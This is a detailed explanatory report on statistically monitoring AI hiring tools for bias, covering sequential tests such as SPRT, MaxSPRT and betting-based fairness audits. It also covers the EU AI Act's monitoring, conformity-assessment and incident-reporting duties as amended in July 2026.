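Five independent tests would give a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The risk here is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. But the risk rises with each additional look, and an analyst who never stops looking is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

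If the number of looks is fixed in advance, using a stricter significance level at each look can keep the overall risk of a false alarm down. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article* reports that McPherson, a statistician, calculated that ten looks at a level of 1.07 percent each keep the overall risk at 5 percent. This suits a clinical trial, which has a planned end. The number of looks is harder to fix in advance for a hiring tool, because it may stay in use for years and people will want to check it again whenever there is bad press.

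### The sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in the 1940s, and it lets analysts check the data after every new observation. They calculate how probable the data so far would be if the harm had increased by a specified factor, and divide that by how probable the data would be if it had not. A high ratio is evidence that the harm has increased.

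The mix-ups have a background rate of 1 in 10,000 and a suspected doubling. If μ is the number of cases expected at the background rate and c is the number observed, the ratio is 2ᶜ × e^(−μ). Wald's limits follow from the error rates the analyst will accept. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 80 percent power, the test signals harm when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16. It stops without a signal when the ratio falls to 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

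After 50,000 applications, 5 cases would be normal. If the test is still running and has counted 12 cases, the ratio is about 28 and the test signals. With 4 cases, the ratio is 0.11 and the test ends without a signal. With 5 to 11 cases, the test continues.

The test's weak point is the specified factor. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* that a badly chosen factor can delay a signal or cause the test to miss it. Suppose the analyst tests for a fivefold increase, so that the ratio is 5ᶜ × e^(−4μ), but the true rate has doubled. Ten cases where five are normal give a ratio of 0.02. The test would stop and dismiss a real doubling, because ten cases are more consistent with no increase than with a fivefold one.

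The maximised version, MaxSPRT, avoids that choice by using the increase that best fits the data, which is c/μ. The ratio becomes (c/μ)ᶜ × e^(μ−c), as long as c is above μ. This makes the evidence look as strong as possible, so the limit for a signal has to be higher. Kulldorff and Silva (2015) calculated exact limits in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*. The limit is about 38 if surveillance ends once the background rate would have produced 20 cases. Twelve cases where five were expected give a ratio of 33, just below the limit, and a thirteenth would trigger the signal.

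With that plan, MaxSPRT detects a doubled rate 92 percent of the time, on average after enough uses to produce about seven cases at the normal rate. For the hiring tool, monitoring lasts for at most 200,000 applications, and detection typically takes about 70,000, or less than two weeks of use. The same plan detects a 50 percent increase only 45 percent of the time, and raising that to 98 percent requires monitoring up to a million applications.

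MaxSPRT can also signal after a single case, if that case comes within roughly the first 100 applications. Kulldorff and Silva show that waiting for at least three cases makes the test more likely to detect a doubled rate, and faster on average, because the analyst can then use a lower threshold for later signals.

Vaccine researchers routinely use MaxSPRT, often checking the data weekly. Its limits protect only against chance, so a wrong background rate can still set off an alarm. Gandhi and colleagues describe an early signal of a fivefold risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after the shingles vaccine Shingrix, but the signal did not persist as surveillance went on. They list possible causes of such false signals, including early recipients who were at higher risk to begin with.

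*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential methods treat data from earlier looks as final. Hiring data would often violate this assumption, because a recruiter may reverse a rejection weeks later or an applicant may withdraw. A monitor could wait until the records stop changing, as some vaccine studies do for 12 weeks, but people keep applying in the meantime.

### Testing by betting

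A newer approach tests the gap between two groups directly, and its end doesn't have to be set in advance. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) adapted it to fairness audits in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*. In their method, an imaginary sceptic bets that a system is unfair. If she makes a lot of money, that is evidence that the system is unfair.

Suppose that she starts with one euro and that each round consists of one man's application and one woman's. Before seeing the results, she chooses a stake λ. Afterwards she multiplies her money by

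1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result)

where a pass counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. With a stake of 0.06, she gains 6 percent if only the man passes and loses 6 percent if only the woman does. Otherwise her money stays the same. If men and women pass at equal rates, gains and losses are equally likely and her expected wealth remains one euro however she bets.

If the auditor accepts a false-alarm risk of α, she declares the system unfair when her wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 euros for a risk of 5 percent. Suppose many sceptics bet against fair systems and stop when they reach 20 euros. If more than one in 20 got there, their average wealth would exceed the one euro each started with, which is impossible in a fair game. This holds no matter how long they play or how often they check, and the general result is called Ville's inequality.

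Wald's ratio can also be treated as winnings, because its expected value is also one if there is no harm. An analyst who wants to keep monitoring indefinitely can drop the lower limit and signal harm when the ratio reaches 20.

With selection rates of 10 and 9 percent, only the man passes in 9.1 percent of rounds and only the woman in 8.1 percent. At a stake of 0.06, the sceptic would need about 10,000 rounds on average to turn one euro into 20. But that stake is almost ideal for this gap, which she can't know beforehand. Chugg and colleagues use a rule that adjusts the stake, including its direction, according to earlier rounds. The rule needs some rounds to find a good stake, so the real total would be higher. As with the fixed test, halving the gap makes the number of rounds needed at least about four times as large.

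They compared betting with conventional tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test on each new batch without correction was occasionally faster than betting, but only with a false-alarm rate of around 50 percent or more. Halving the permitted risk of a false alarm with every batch restored the protection in stable data but usually made the test slower than betting. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, and betting detected the change while keeping false alarms within the limit.

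The method is not guaranteed to catch a gap that later disappears. A faulty update that was live for a month might cause harm and be gone before the sceptic had won enough. She can lower that risk by starting new games regularly, but then she has to divide her money among them.

Betting also handles several groups by dividing the money. For J + 1 groups, Chugg and colleagues play J games, each between two groups, and raise the limit to J/α. Four ethnic groups require three games, so the limit is 60 at α = 0.05. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that averaging the winnings instead needs no further correction, even if the games depend on one another, as they do when subgroups overlap.

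Betting can also help with unrepresentative data. If the auditor knows how likely each kind of person was to end up in her sample, she can give more weight to those it under-represents, though the test then takes longer. But nobody knows those probabilities when applicants choose whether to state their ethnicity. Chugg and colleagues' method can use estimates instead, but only if the auditor can put an upper limit on their error.

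Few regulators would insist on a gap of exactly zero. With a tolerance of half a point, only the part of the gap above the tolerance helps detection, so a one-point gap takes about as many uses to detect as a half-point gap would without the tolerance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) studied outside auditors who can submit only a limited number of queries to a system. When the gap was close to the tolerance, the auditors often used up their queries without reaching a conclusion. Seeing the system's scores as well as its decisions sometimes helped, but not reliably in these close cases. A law that sets a limit on the gap would therefore also need to specify what happens when an audit is inconclusive.

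### Monitors on real data

In the past two years, researchers have applied these methods beyond fairness audits. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, monitored models that predict which US mortgage borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, far more people refinance, and the model's total is wrong even if it still picks out the right borrowers. Xu therefore takes each month's actual total as given and tests only which loans make it up. On data from 2016 to 2025, a monitor of the total passed its limit of 20 in January 2018, while a monitor of the link between scores and repayments never did. A more sensitive rule, with weaker protection against false alarms, signaled in April 2018 that this link had weakened in a model nobody had updated since 2015.

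A hiring monitor could similarly take the number of people each employer shortlists in a month as given and test the split between men and women. A hiring boom or freeze would then not look like a change in fairness.

Privacy may be less of an obstacle to pooling than employers fear. *Differentially Private E-Values* (2025) adds random noise to the calculations so that the results reveal little about any individual. In its experiment, a monitor with the noise detected a model's deterioration about as quickly as a monitor without it.

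The most serious warning comes from *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026). Han and Qu used a betting-style monitor to decide when a forecasting system should adjust itself, on data such as weather, traffic and electricity use. The monitor's guarantee against false alarms required that the order of the monitored scores carry no information. The monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial scores that met this condition, but in all 135 runs on the real data.

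Some of those alarms could have reflected real changes, since nobody had established that the data were stable. But Han and Qu also ran the whole system on artificial data without any drift, and it raised alarms in all 60 runs. The system's scores therefore broke the condition even without drift, although the experiment did not show which part of the system was responsible. In one case, repeated alarms kept triggering automatic adjustments until the forecast error was about 12 times what it would have been without the adjustments.

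Chugg and colleagues' test instead assumes that in a fair system, neither group has an advantage in the next round given everything that came before. Hiring data could violate this assumption too, for instance if the men in the pairs come mostly from one employer and the women from another. Pairing applicants for the same vacancy in the same week would remove much of the problem. Han and Qu recommend that anyone who deploys such a monitor first run that exact setup on data with no real change and publish how often it raises an alarm.

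## The EU AI Act: conformity assessment and monitoring duties

The company behind the hypothetical CV-screening tool handles enough applications to detect a one-point gap between men and women within weeks. It may still prefer not to look, because monitoring costs money and a bad result could drive customers away. The AI Act is the European Union's main attempt to make providers look for such harms and correct them.

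The EU amended the Act in July 2026, before most of the rules on high-risk systems had taken effect. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, gives the current wording. The main duties for hiring tools start in December 2027, so no company has yet had to take a hiring tool through the whole procedure.

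### Before release

Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A provider that believes its tool poses no significant risk can record its reasons and register the tool as an exception. An authority can overrule that decision and fine a provider that misclassified its tool to avoid the rules.

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider starts with the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse. For the CV tool, these might include lower scores for women and recruiters following the scores without thinking. The provider then has to reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable. The Act sets no threshold, so at first the provider decides whether a one-point gap is acceptable.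 If monitoring later reveals a new risk, the provider has to evaluate that too.

Article 9 also requires tests before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider sets beforehand. The company might decide to release the tool only if the 95 percent confidence interval rules out a gap of two points or more to women's disadvantage. In a test on 5,000 CVs, half from women, with a pass rate of about 10 percent, the interval extends about 1.7 points either side of the measured gap. The tool would then need a measured gap below about 0.3 points, and a perfectly fair tool would fail by chance about a third of the time. The Act largely lets the company choose whether to run a larger test or loosen the threshold.

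Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. Repeated rejection of one person by many employers using the same system arguably qualifies, because the provider could train different models for different employers. The combined effect of several competing tools probably doesn't, since no single provider can eliminate it through design.

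Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically so that people can trace what a system did and monitor it. The Act lists what these logs must contain for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, but not for hiring tools. The provider of a hiring tool therefore decides whether to record, for example, which version of the model produced a score.

Providers and employers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. That is a short time for tracing the people affected by a rare harm. If the error with the prison teacher affects 20 people a year and someone discovers it after two years, about 40 people will have been affected. A provider that deletes its logs after six months can trace about ten of them. It must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but that describes the tool and doesn't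 identify the applicants.

Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, with written procedures for testing, handling data, changing the system, monitoring it and reporting incidents. It must also set out which managers are responsible. Providers can adapt these procedures to their size, an option the July amendment explicitly extended to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to 150 million euros. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives these figures. But a company's size is a poor guide to how many people it affects. A software firm with 100 employees could score two million applications a year. The Act still requires smaller firms to keep the rigour needed for compliance, and Article 72 ties the monitoring effort to the technology and its risks, with no mention of company size.

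The company then assesses its own work, without an outside body. Under Article 43 and Annex VI, it checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the technical documentation shows compliance with the requirements, and that the development process and the planned monitoring match the documentation. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. Providers of biometric systems need an outside assessment if they have not fully applied official technical standards, but providers of hiring tools do not, even where no standards exist.

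The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools if self-assessment proves ineffective. That would make it harder for a company to accept its own weak tests, but an outside assessor would also see too few rare cases before release.

Many companies also build their tools on someone else's language model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined such a case with a bank's software and compliance teams in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. In their scenario, the outside model reads CVs, scores applicants and helps produce the shortlist. They turned Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist of questions for the tool's provider, and concluded that the provider may lack the technical information to answer them, both before and after release. The provider is still responsible for compliance. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information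 and technical access that the provider needs, and the July amendment added fines for breaking this duty. But a small software firm may have little power to negotiate with a large model developer.

### Testing on real applicants

Article 60 lets a provider test a hiring tool in real conditions before releasing it. The provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, the public body that supervises such systems in each country. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A test can last six months and may be extended by another six. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without disadvantage, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the tool's decisions.

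An average customer of the company receives about 3,350 applications in six months. The provider would need about eight such employers to have a good chance of detecting a one-point gap, even if every applicant took part. People who fear that the tool will treat them unfairly may refuse, which would bias the result. Others may agree only because they worry that refusing would count against them, in which case their consent isn't freely given.

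Despite these problems, such a test could be the first stage of a phased evaluation, in which the provider adds users gradually and decides after each stage whether to continue. The Act doesn't require this, so a provider can skip real-world testing and sell the tool to all 300 employers on the day it signs the declaration.

### Monitoring and correction

Once a system is released, Article 72 requires its provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. This is closer to the Vaccine Safety Datalink than to voluntary reports of vaccine side effects. The provider must write the monitoring plan before release because the plan is part of the technical documentation.

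Providers must set thresholds in advance for their tests before release, but Article 72 contains no similar rule for monitoring. It also doesn't specify which groups to compare or how often. It refers to data that deployers "may" provide, which does not clearly oblige employers to report whom they interviewed and hired. A provider that wants this information would do well to require it in its contracts.

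Article 20 sets out what a provider must do when monitoring reveals a problem. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct it, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it, and inform its customers. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authority. Article 73 sets out a separate duty to report serious incidents.

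The consequences of a one-point gap are less clear. The Act requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them. The company could argue that it had done so, that the remaining gap was within its thresholds, and that the tool therefore complied with the Act.

Article 82 allows an authority to act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. This power matters most when tools that passed their tests cause cumulative harm. If the authority finds such a risk after evaluating the system and consulting the body responsible for the fundamental right at stake, such as an equality body, it must require the provider or another responsible company to remove the risk. The European Commission then reviews whether the measure was justified.

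The authority would have to show that the risk goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, a definition the Act takes from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. A company could reply that a one-point gap is smaller than the differences between human recruiters. The authority could point out that 10,000 fewer applications from women are forwarded each year. Neither regulation settles how to weigh a small effect on each person against a large total.

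The authority needs a reason to investigate before it does any of this. That reason can be a warning from the provider or an employer, or a complaint, which anyone may submit under Article 85. Employers must tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system, and under Article 86 an applicant can ask for an explanation of its role in a decision that significantly affects her. The prison teacher might discover the error from such an explanation. A woman who narrowly missed the shortlist would probably receive an accurate explanation of her own score but learn nothing about the gap.

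When it investigates, the authority can demand the documentation, the data used to train and test the system, and the logs. It can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other methods have failed. Equality bodies can get documents through the authority and, if these don't settle the matter, ask it to organise a technical test. They could use the test to submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. If the provider, or another company in its group, also developed the general-purpose model inside the system, the Commission's AI Office usually takes over from the national authority.

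### When an update needs a new assessment

The provider assesses the tool as it is on release but may retrain it every month. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements. A change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system also counts.

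Monthly retraining of the CV tool would not require a new assessment if the provider had defined the retraining and its effects on performance in the original documentation. Correcting the error with the prison teacher probably wouldn't require one either, provided the correction had no wider effects. Replacing the language model that reads the CVs probably would require one, unless the provider had planned the replacement, because both accuracy and bias could change. Selling the tool to help decide promotions would also require one, since the provider assessed it only for recruitment.

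Without an exception for planned changes, a company that retrained its tool every month might have to assess it twelve times a year. But the exception also gives providers a reason to describe planned changes broadly. A provider that had announced "regular retraining to improve performance" could try to claim that almost any update was planned. The Commission must publish guidelines on substantial modifications, which could limit this.

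Small updates can also add up. After a year of monthly updates, a system may differ greatly from the version the provider assessed, even if each update changed little. A careful provider would compare every new version with the assessed version as well as with the previous one. It would also need a contract that bars the developer of the underlying language model from changing the model without notice.

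### What employers have to do

Article 26 requires employers to follow the provider's instructions and assign a competent person to oversee the tool. Oversight may not help much if that person simply trusts the scores, as participants often did in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

Employers must also monitor the tool, but only on the basis of the provider's instructions. An employer must count applicants and shortlisted candidates by sex every quarter if the instructions require it. If the instructions mention only technical faults, Article 26 does not seem to require the employer to compare groups. The provider writes the instructions and has a commercial reason to keep them undemanding.

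An employer with reason to think that the tool presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. This could stop harm quickly, but it also discourages employers from checking for gaps, because finding one could interrupt their hiring. Most employers are also too small to detect a one-point gap even if they try. If one employer suspends the tool, the other 299 can keep using it until the provider or an authority acts.

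An employer takes on all the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the tool, modifies it substantially or turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one. A company that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants could therefore become responsible for risk management, conformity assessment and post-market monitoring. The chatbot's developer normally has to help by providing information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

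Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect and how it could harm those groups. They must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the deployers will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the market surveillance authority.

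The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that buys the CV tool would have to do this assessment, but an ordinary supermarket chain would not, even if it screened far more people. The supermarket may still need a data protection impact assessment under EU data protection law. The duty applies to the first use of the system. Deployers must update the assessment when they consider that something in it has changed, but Article 27 sets no date for checking whether the predictions were right.

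### A monitoring plan for the CV tool

The Act leaves the content of the monitoring plan mostly to the provider. A serious plan for the CV tool might look like this, with thresholds that are illustrative and have no official status.

| Check | Data and comparison | How often | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall gap between men and women | Results from all employers, compared within each vacancy | Weekly | Strong evidence of a gap above half a point | Find the cause within two weeks; undo the latest update if it is responsible |
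| Gaps at single employers | Selection rates by sex, age, ethnicity and disability at each employer | Quarterly | An impact ratio below 0.8 that chance does not explain | Inform the employer; review its settings and a sample of rejected CVs |
| Repeated rejection | People who applied to at least five employers, compared with what independent decisions would produce | Quarterly | More people rejected everywhere than a limit set before release | Reread their CVs; offer employers different models |
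| Rare serious errors | Complaints, recruiters' corrections, and low scores for people who seem to fit the job | Daily | One confirmed case | Search the logs for similar cases; correct the tool; rescore those affected |
| Effects of updates | A fixed set of CVs, including pairs that differ only in the name, scored by the new, previous and original versions | Before each update | A change of more than half a point in any group's selection rate | Hold back the update and investigate |

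The weekly check needs a sequential test, and the company needs to justify its tolerance of half a percentage point. With a million applications from women a year, a gap just under that tolerance would still keep nearly 5,000 applications from reaching a recruiter. The company could choose a smaller tolerance, but it would then have to investigate more often.

Rereading random CVs is a poor way to find rare errors. If nine in ten applicants fail and recruiters reread 500 rejected CVs a month, they would come across the error with the prison teacher about once in 15 years. The plan therefore relies on complaints and on low scores that look out of place. After one confirmed case, the provider can search its logs for everyone to whom the tool attributed a criminal record. The search will find more of these people if the provider keeps its logs for longer than six months, as far as data protection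 law allows.

To check for repeated rejection, the provider must link one person's applications to different employers. If contracts or data protection law prevent this, the provider could ask applicants for permission. The plan should also name someone who can stop an update or disable the tool without the sales department's approval. Otherwise the company might respond to an inconvenient alarm by raising the alarm threshold.

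### What changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for hiring tools were due to apply. It postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and welfare, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

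The recitals, which give the reasons for a law, cite delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The Act presumes that a provider that follows an official European standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Without standards, a company has to work out for itself what "an appropriate level of accuracy" means for a CV tool. The Commission can issue its own specifications if the standards do not appear.

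According to FPF, the standards were late and much of the guidance was unfinished in summer 2026. In May, the Commission had published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and it consulted on them until 23 July. Every EU country should have designated its authorities by August 2025, but only five (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) had formally notified the Commission of their main contact authority, and three more had done so subject to final national approval. Providers in most of the EU would therefore have had trouble finding out whom to contact about a harmful system.

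The amendment also changed the rules on monitoring plans. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026, listing what every plan must include. Now the Commission only has to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. This template is voluntary according to the recitals, although the article does not use that word. Companies that wait for it will have three months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

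The European Union justified the change by saying that providers need flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisations. A hiring company has to watch for gaps between groups, while the maker of a heart monitor has to watch for missed diagnoses. A binding template for both could be too vague to help either, or force them to collect useless data. It might also discourage better methods if companies stuck to the listed ones for legal safety.

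But a provider that chooses its own measures can choose ones that make its tool look better. One company might report only its overall gap, which can hide large gaps at single employers, as at pymetrics. Another might report gaps by vacancy, where small numbers hide almost any gap. An authority could not compare their figures or combine them to find a harm that spans several tools. The Vaccine Safety Datalink avoids this problem with a common format. The EU could have required all providers to report a few common measures, such as applicants and selection rates by sex for each employer and version, and let them choose the rest. Nobody knows whether the binding template would have included anything so specific.

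### Sensitive data for detecting bias

The amendment made it easier to monitor systems for bias. Despite the restrictions in EU data protection law, the Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or religion, to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this to deployers, because the choices of a deployer, such as an employer, can cause bias too. It also covers systems that are not high-risk, and it already applies.

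Employers may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, record why they needed the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Sex and age are not on the list of sensitive data, so checks for bias by sex or age fall under the ordinary data protection rules.

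Article 4a doesn't oblige employers to check for bias, and applicants can still decline to state their ethnicity. Employers that use such data may not pass it on or give other parties access to it, which makes pooling difficult. Each employer could run the same analysis on its own records and send the provider only totals, much as the members of the Datalink do. But totals can identify people in very small groups, so an employer with three deaf applicants might have to leave them out.

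### Tools released before the deadline

Many hiring tools may never have to meet the new requirements. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems released before the deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For hiring tools, that deadline is now 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that the cut-off for existing systems moved with the other dates.

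The exemption covers a type and model of system, not just the copies already sold. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that a provider qualifies if it lawfully placed one unit on the market before the deadline. If the CV company sold its tool to a single employer in November 2027, it could go on selling the same design to hundreds of others for years without needing a conformity assessment or monitoring plan. The rules on prohibited practices would still apply, as would data protection and discrimination law.

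A company that built its tool before the requirements existed may no longer have the records to document how it trained the tool, so without some exemption, employers might lose a working system overnight. But the exemption has little to do with risk. Two employers could use equally harmful tools, and only the newer tool's provider would have monitoring duties under the Act. The cutoff date also gives companies an incentive to release products early.

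How long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a "significant change". The original Act's recitals treat this as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". But the definition of a substantial modification refers to changes the provider planned in its first conformity assessment, and an exempt tool never had one. If authorities interpret "significant change" strictly, most tools will lose the exemption fairly soon, because their providers will want to replace ageing language models. A strict interpretation could also discourage improvements, because a provider that redesigned its tool to remove a bias would take on all the duties it had avoided. Authorities could reduce that problem by treating narrow corrections as insignificant.

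Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. A city council's hiring tool would therefore come under the Act eventually, while a private company's might not. It is unclear what happens if a provider sells the same tool to both. If the product counts as intended for public authorities, the provider may have to make the whole product comply by 2030, which would also benefit people applying to private employers.

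### Whether the monitoring duties already apply

The amendment left it unclear when the monitoring duties start to apply. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the main duties of providers and deployers. Articles 72 and 73, on post-market monitoring and serious incidents, are in Chapter IX. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the general starting date is still 2 August 2026 except for provisions with their own dates, and these two articles have none, so on a literal reading they already apply.

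Supporters of the literal reading can point out that lawmakers named the postponed sections precisely and rewrote part of Article 72 in the same regulation without postponing it. Lawmakers may have wanted providers to start monitoring before the other requirements took effect, since systems in use can already harm people.

On the opposite reading, the duties in Articles 72 and 73 do not yet apply to any system, because they cover "high-risk AI systems" and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. Article 72 also requires providers to check continuing compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. The monitoring plan is part of technical documentation that no provider has to write yet, and guidance on the plan is not due until September 2027.

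The European Union's recitals offer some support for this second reading. One recital lists Articles 72 and 73 among the high-risk rules to be copied into equivalent provisions for machinery, which are to apply by 2 August 2028, in line with "the relevant high-risk AI system rules". This suggests that lawmakers thought of monitoring as part of the postponed package. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* also omits post-market monitoring from its list of rules that authorities can now enforce, though it does not discuss the question.

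The exemption for earlier systems makes the literal reading even harder to defend for hiring tools. Because any tool on the market today was released before December 2027, the Act will apply to its provider only if the design changes significantly after that date. One could argue that the exemption itself takes effect only in December 2027, but the provider would then have to monitor its tool for sixteen months and could stop on the day the main requirements began, which lawmakers can hardly have intended.

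The second reading therefore seems more convincing, but the text does not rule out the first, and an authority could adopt it. A cautious provider could begin monitoring now and have more than a year of data on selection rates and errors before December 2027. It could use that data to set thresholds for the next version. If most providers wait, authorities will probably receive few incident reports about hiring tools before that date.

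## Serious incident reports and AI incident databases

Most of what a provider learns from monitoring stays inside the company, but Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* reproduces the provision with definitions.

### What a provider has to report, and when

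A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power supply
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Hiring tools rarely kill anyone or cut off the electricity, so for them nearly everything depends on fundamental rights, which include protection from discrimination.

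The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The Act also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

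If a provider needs more time to gather the facts, it can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. The Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). There seems to be no final version yet. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the July 2026 amendment. *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), the Commission's summary of a November meeting with national representatives, mentions discussions of incidents but no finished guidance.

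The start date of the reporting duty is as uncertain as that of the monitoring duties. Latvijas Banka gives December 2027 for hiring tools, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) lists the duty as in force since August 2026.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* also covers employers. An employer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours, and must then inform the distributor and the authority. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the employer must take over the provider's duties, including reporting the incident.

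After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples of such changes include updating the faulty component, overwriting training data and modifying log files. A company that retrains its CV tool every month could easily destroy evidence. It would do better to store a copy of the faulty version, notify the authority and then install the correction, so that applicants don't have to wait for the investigation to end.

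The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must pass reports about fundamental rights to the bodies that protect those rights, and notify the Commission of every serious incident, so reports of the same fault from Spain and Finland should end up in one place. The July amendment sends reports about some systems, including those built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, straight to the Commission's AI Office. The amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the AI Office to inform the authority in the provider's home country, which may not be where the affected applicants live.

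Article 73 leaves the reporting of some harms to other laws. Providers of medical AI report only infringements of fundamental rights under it. The same is true of providers, such as many banks, that already have equivalent reporting duties for their Annex III systems. Article 73 does not apply to cars or aircraft. The draft still lists machinery among the products Article 73 covers, but the July amendment moved machinery into the same group as cars.

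### Harm through someone else's decision

The word "indirectly" in the definition matters because most high-risk systems advise a person who then makes the decision. The European Commission treats an incident as the cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred, or would probably not have occurred, without it. In one of its examples, software misreads a medical image and a doctor therefore chooses the wrong treatment. In another, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining candidates.

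The provider does not have to report harm caused by users' unexpected errors. Recruiters' blind trust in the scores would probably not count as unexpected, since experiments have shown that recruiters readily follow biased recommendations.

The test is harder to apply to a cumulative harm. The CV tool's one-point gap stops 10,000 applications from women from reaching recruiters each year, but no one can say which ones. However, the Act's test is whether the system led to an infringement of legal obligations. It doesn't mention an identified victim, so evidence about the whole group could be enough.

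The provider might also argue that there was no incident. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to achieve the performance stated in the technical documentation. If the company measured the one-point gap before release, judged it acceptable and documented it, the tool is performing as documented. But it would be odd if a provider could avoid reporting a harm by predicting it, and the draft's own example of the biased recruitment system suggests that it can't. The final guidance could resolve this by treating any unlawful disparity as an incident, even if the provider documented it.

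### Discrimination "on a large scale"

The draft sets a higher bar for reporting infringements of fundamental rights than the Act does. The Act requires providers to report harm to health, infrastructure, property and the environment only when it is serious, but does not use the word "serious" for infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission reasons that providers should still read this part narrowly, because the duty as a whole concerns serious incidents. Under the draft, they have to report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights). The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive a stream of reports that require no action.

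That worry is reasonable. If one in 1,000 applicants complained of unfair treatment, there would be 2,000 complaints a year about the CV tool alone, and an authority could miss the important ones. But a reporting rule can require that harm be serious without requiring that it affect many people. A provider must report a single death or a single stay in hospital. Under the draft, it would not have to report that its system had rejected one woman because of her ethnicity, however strong the evidence. The draft is also inconsistent on this point, since its examples of indirect harm include a single person who is denied a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly marked them as unreliable.

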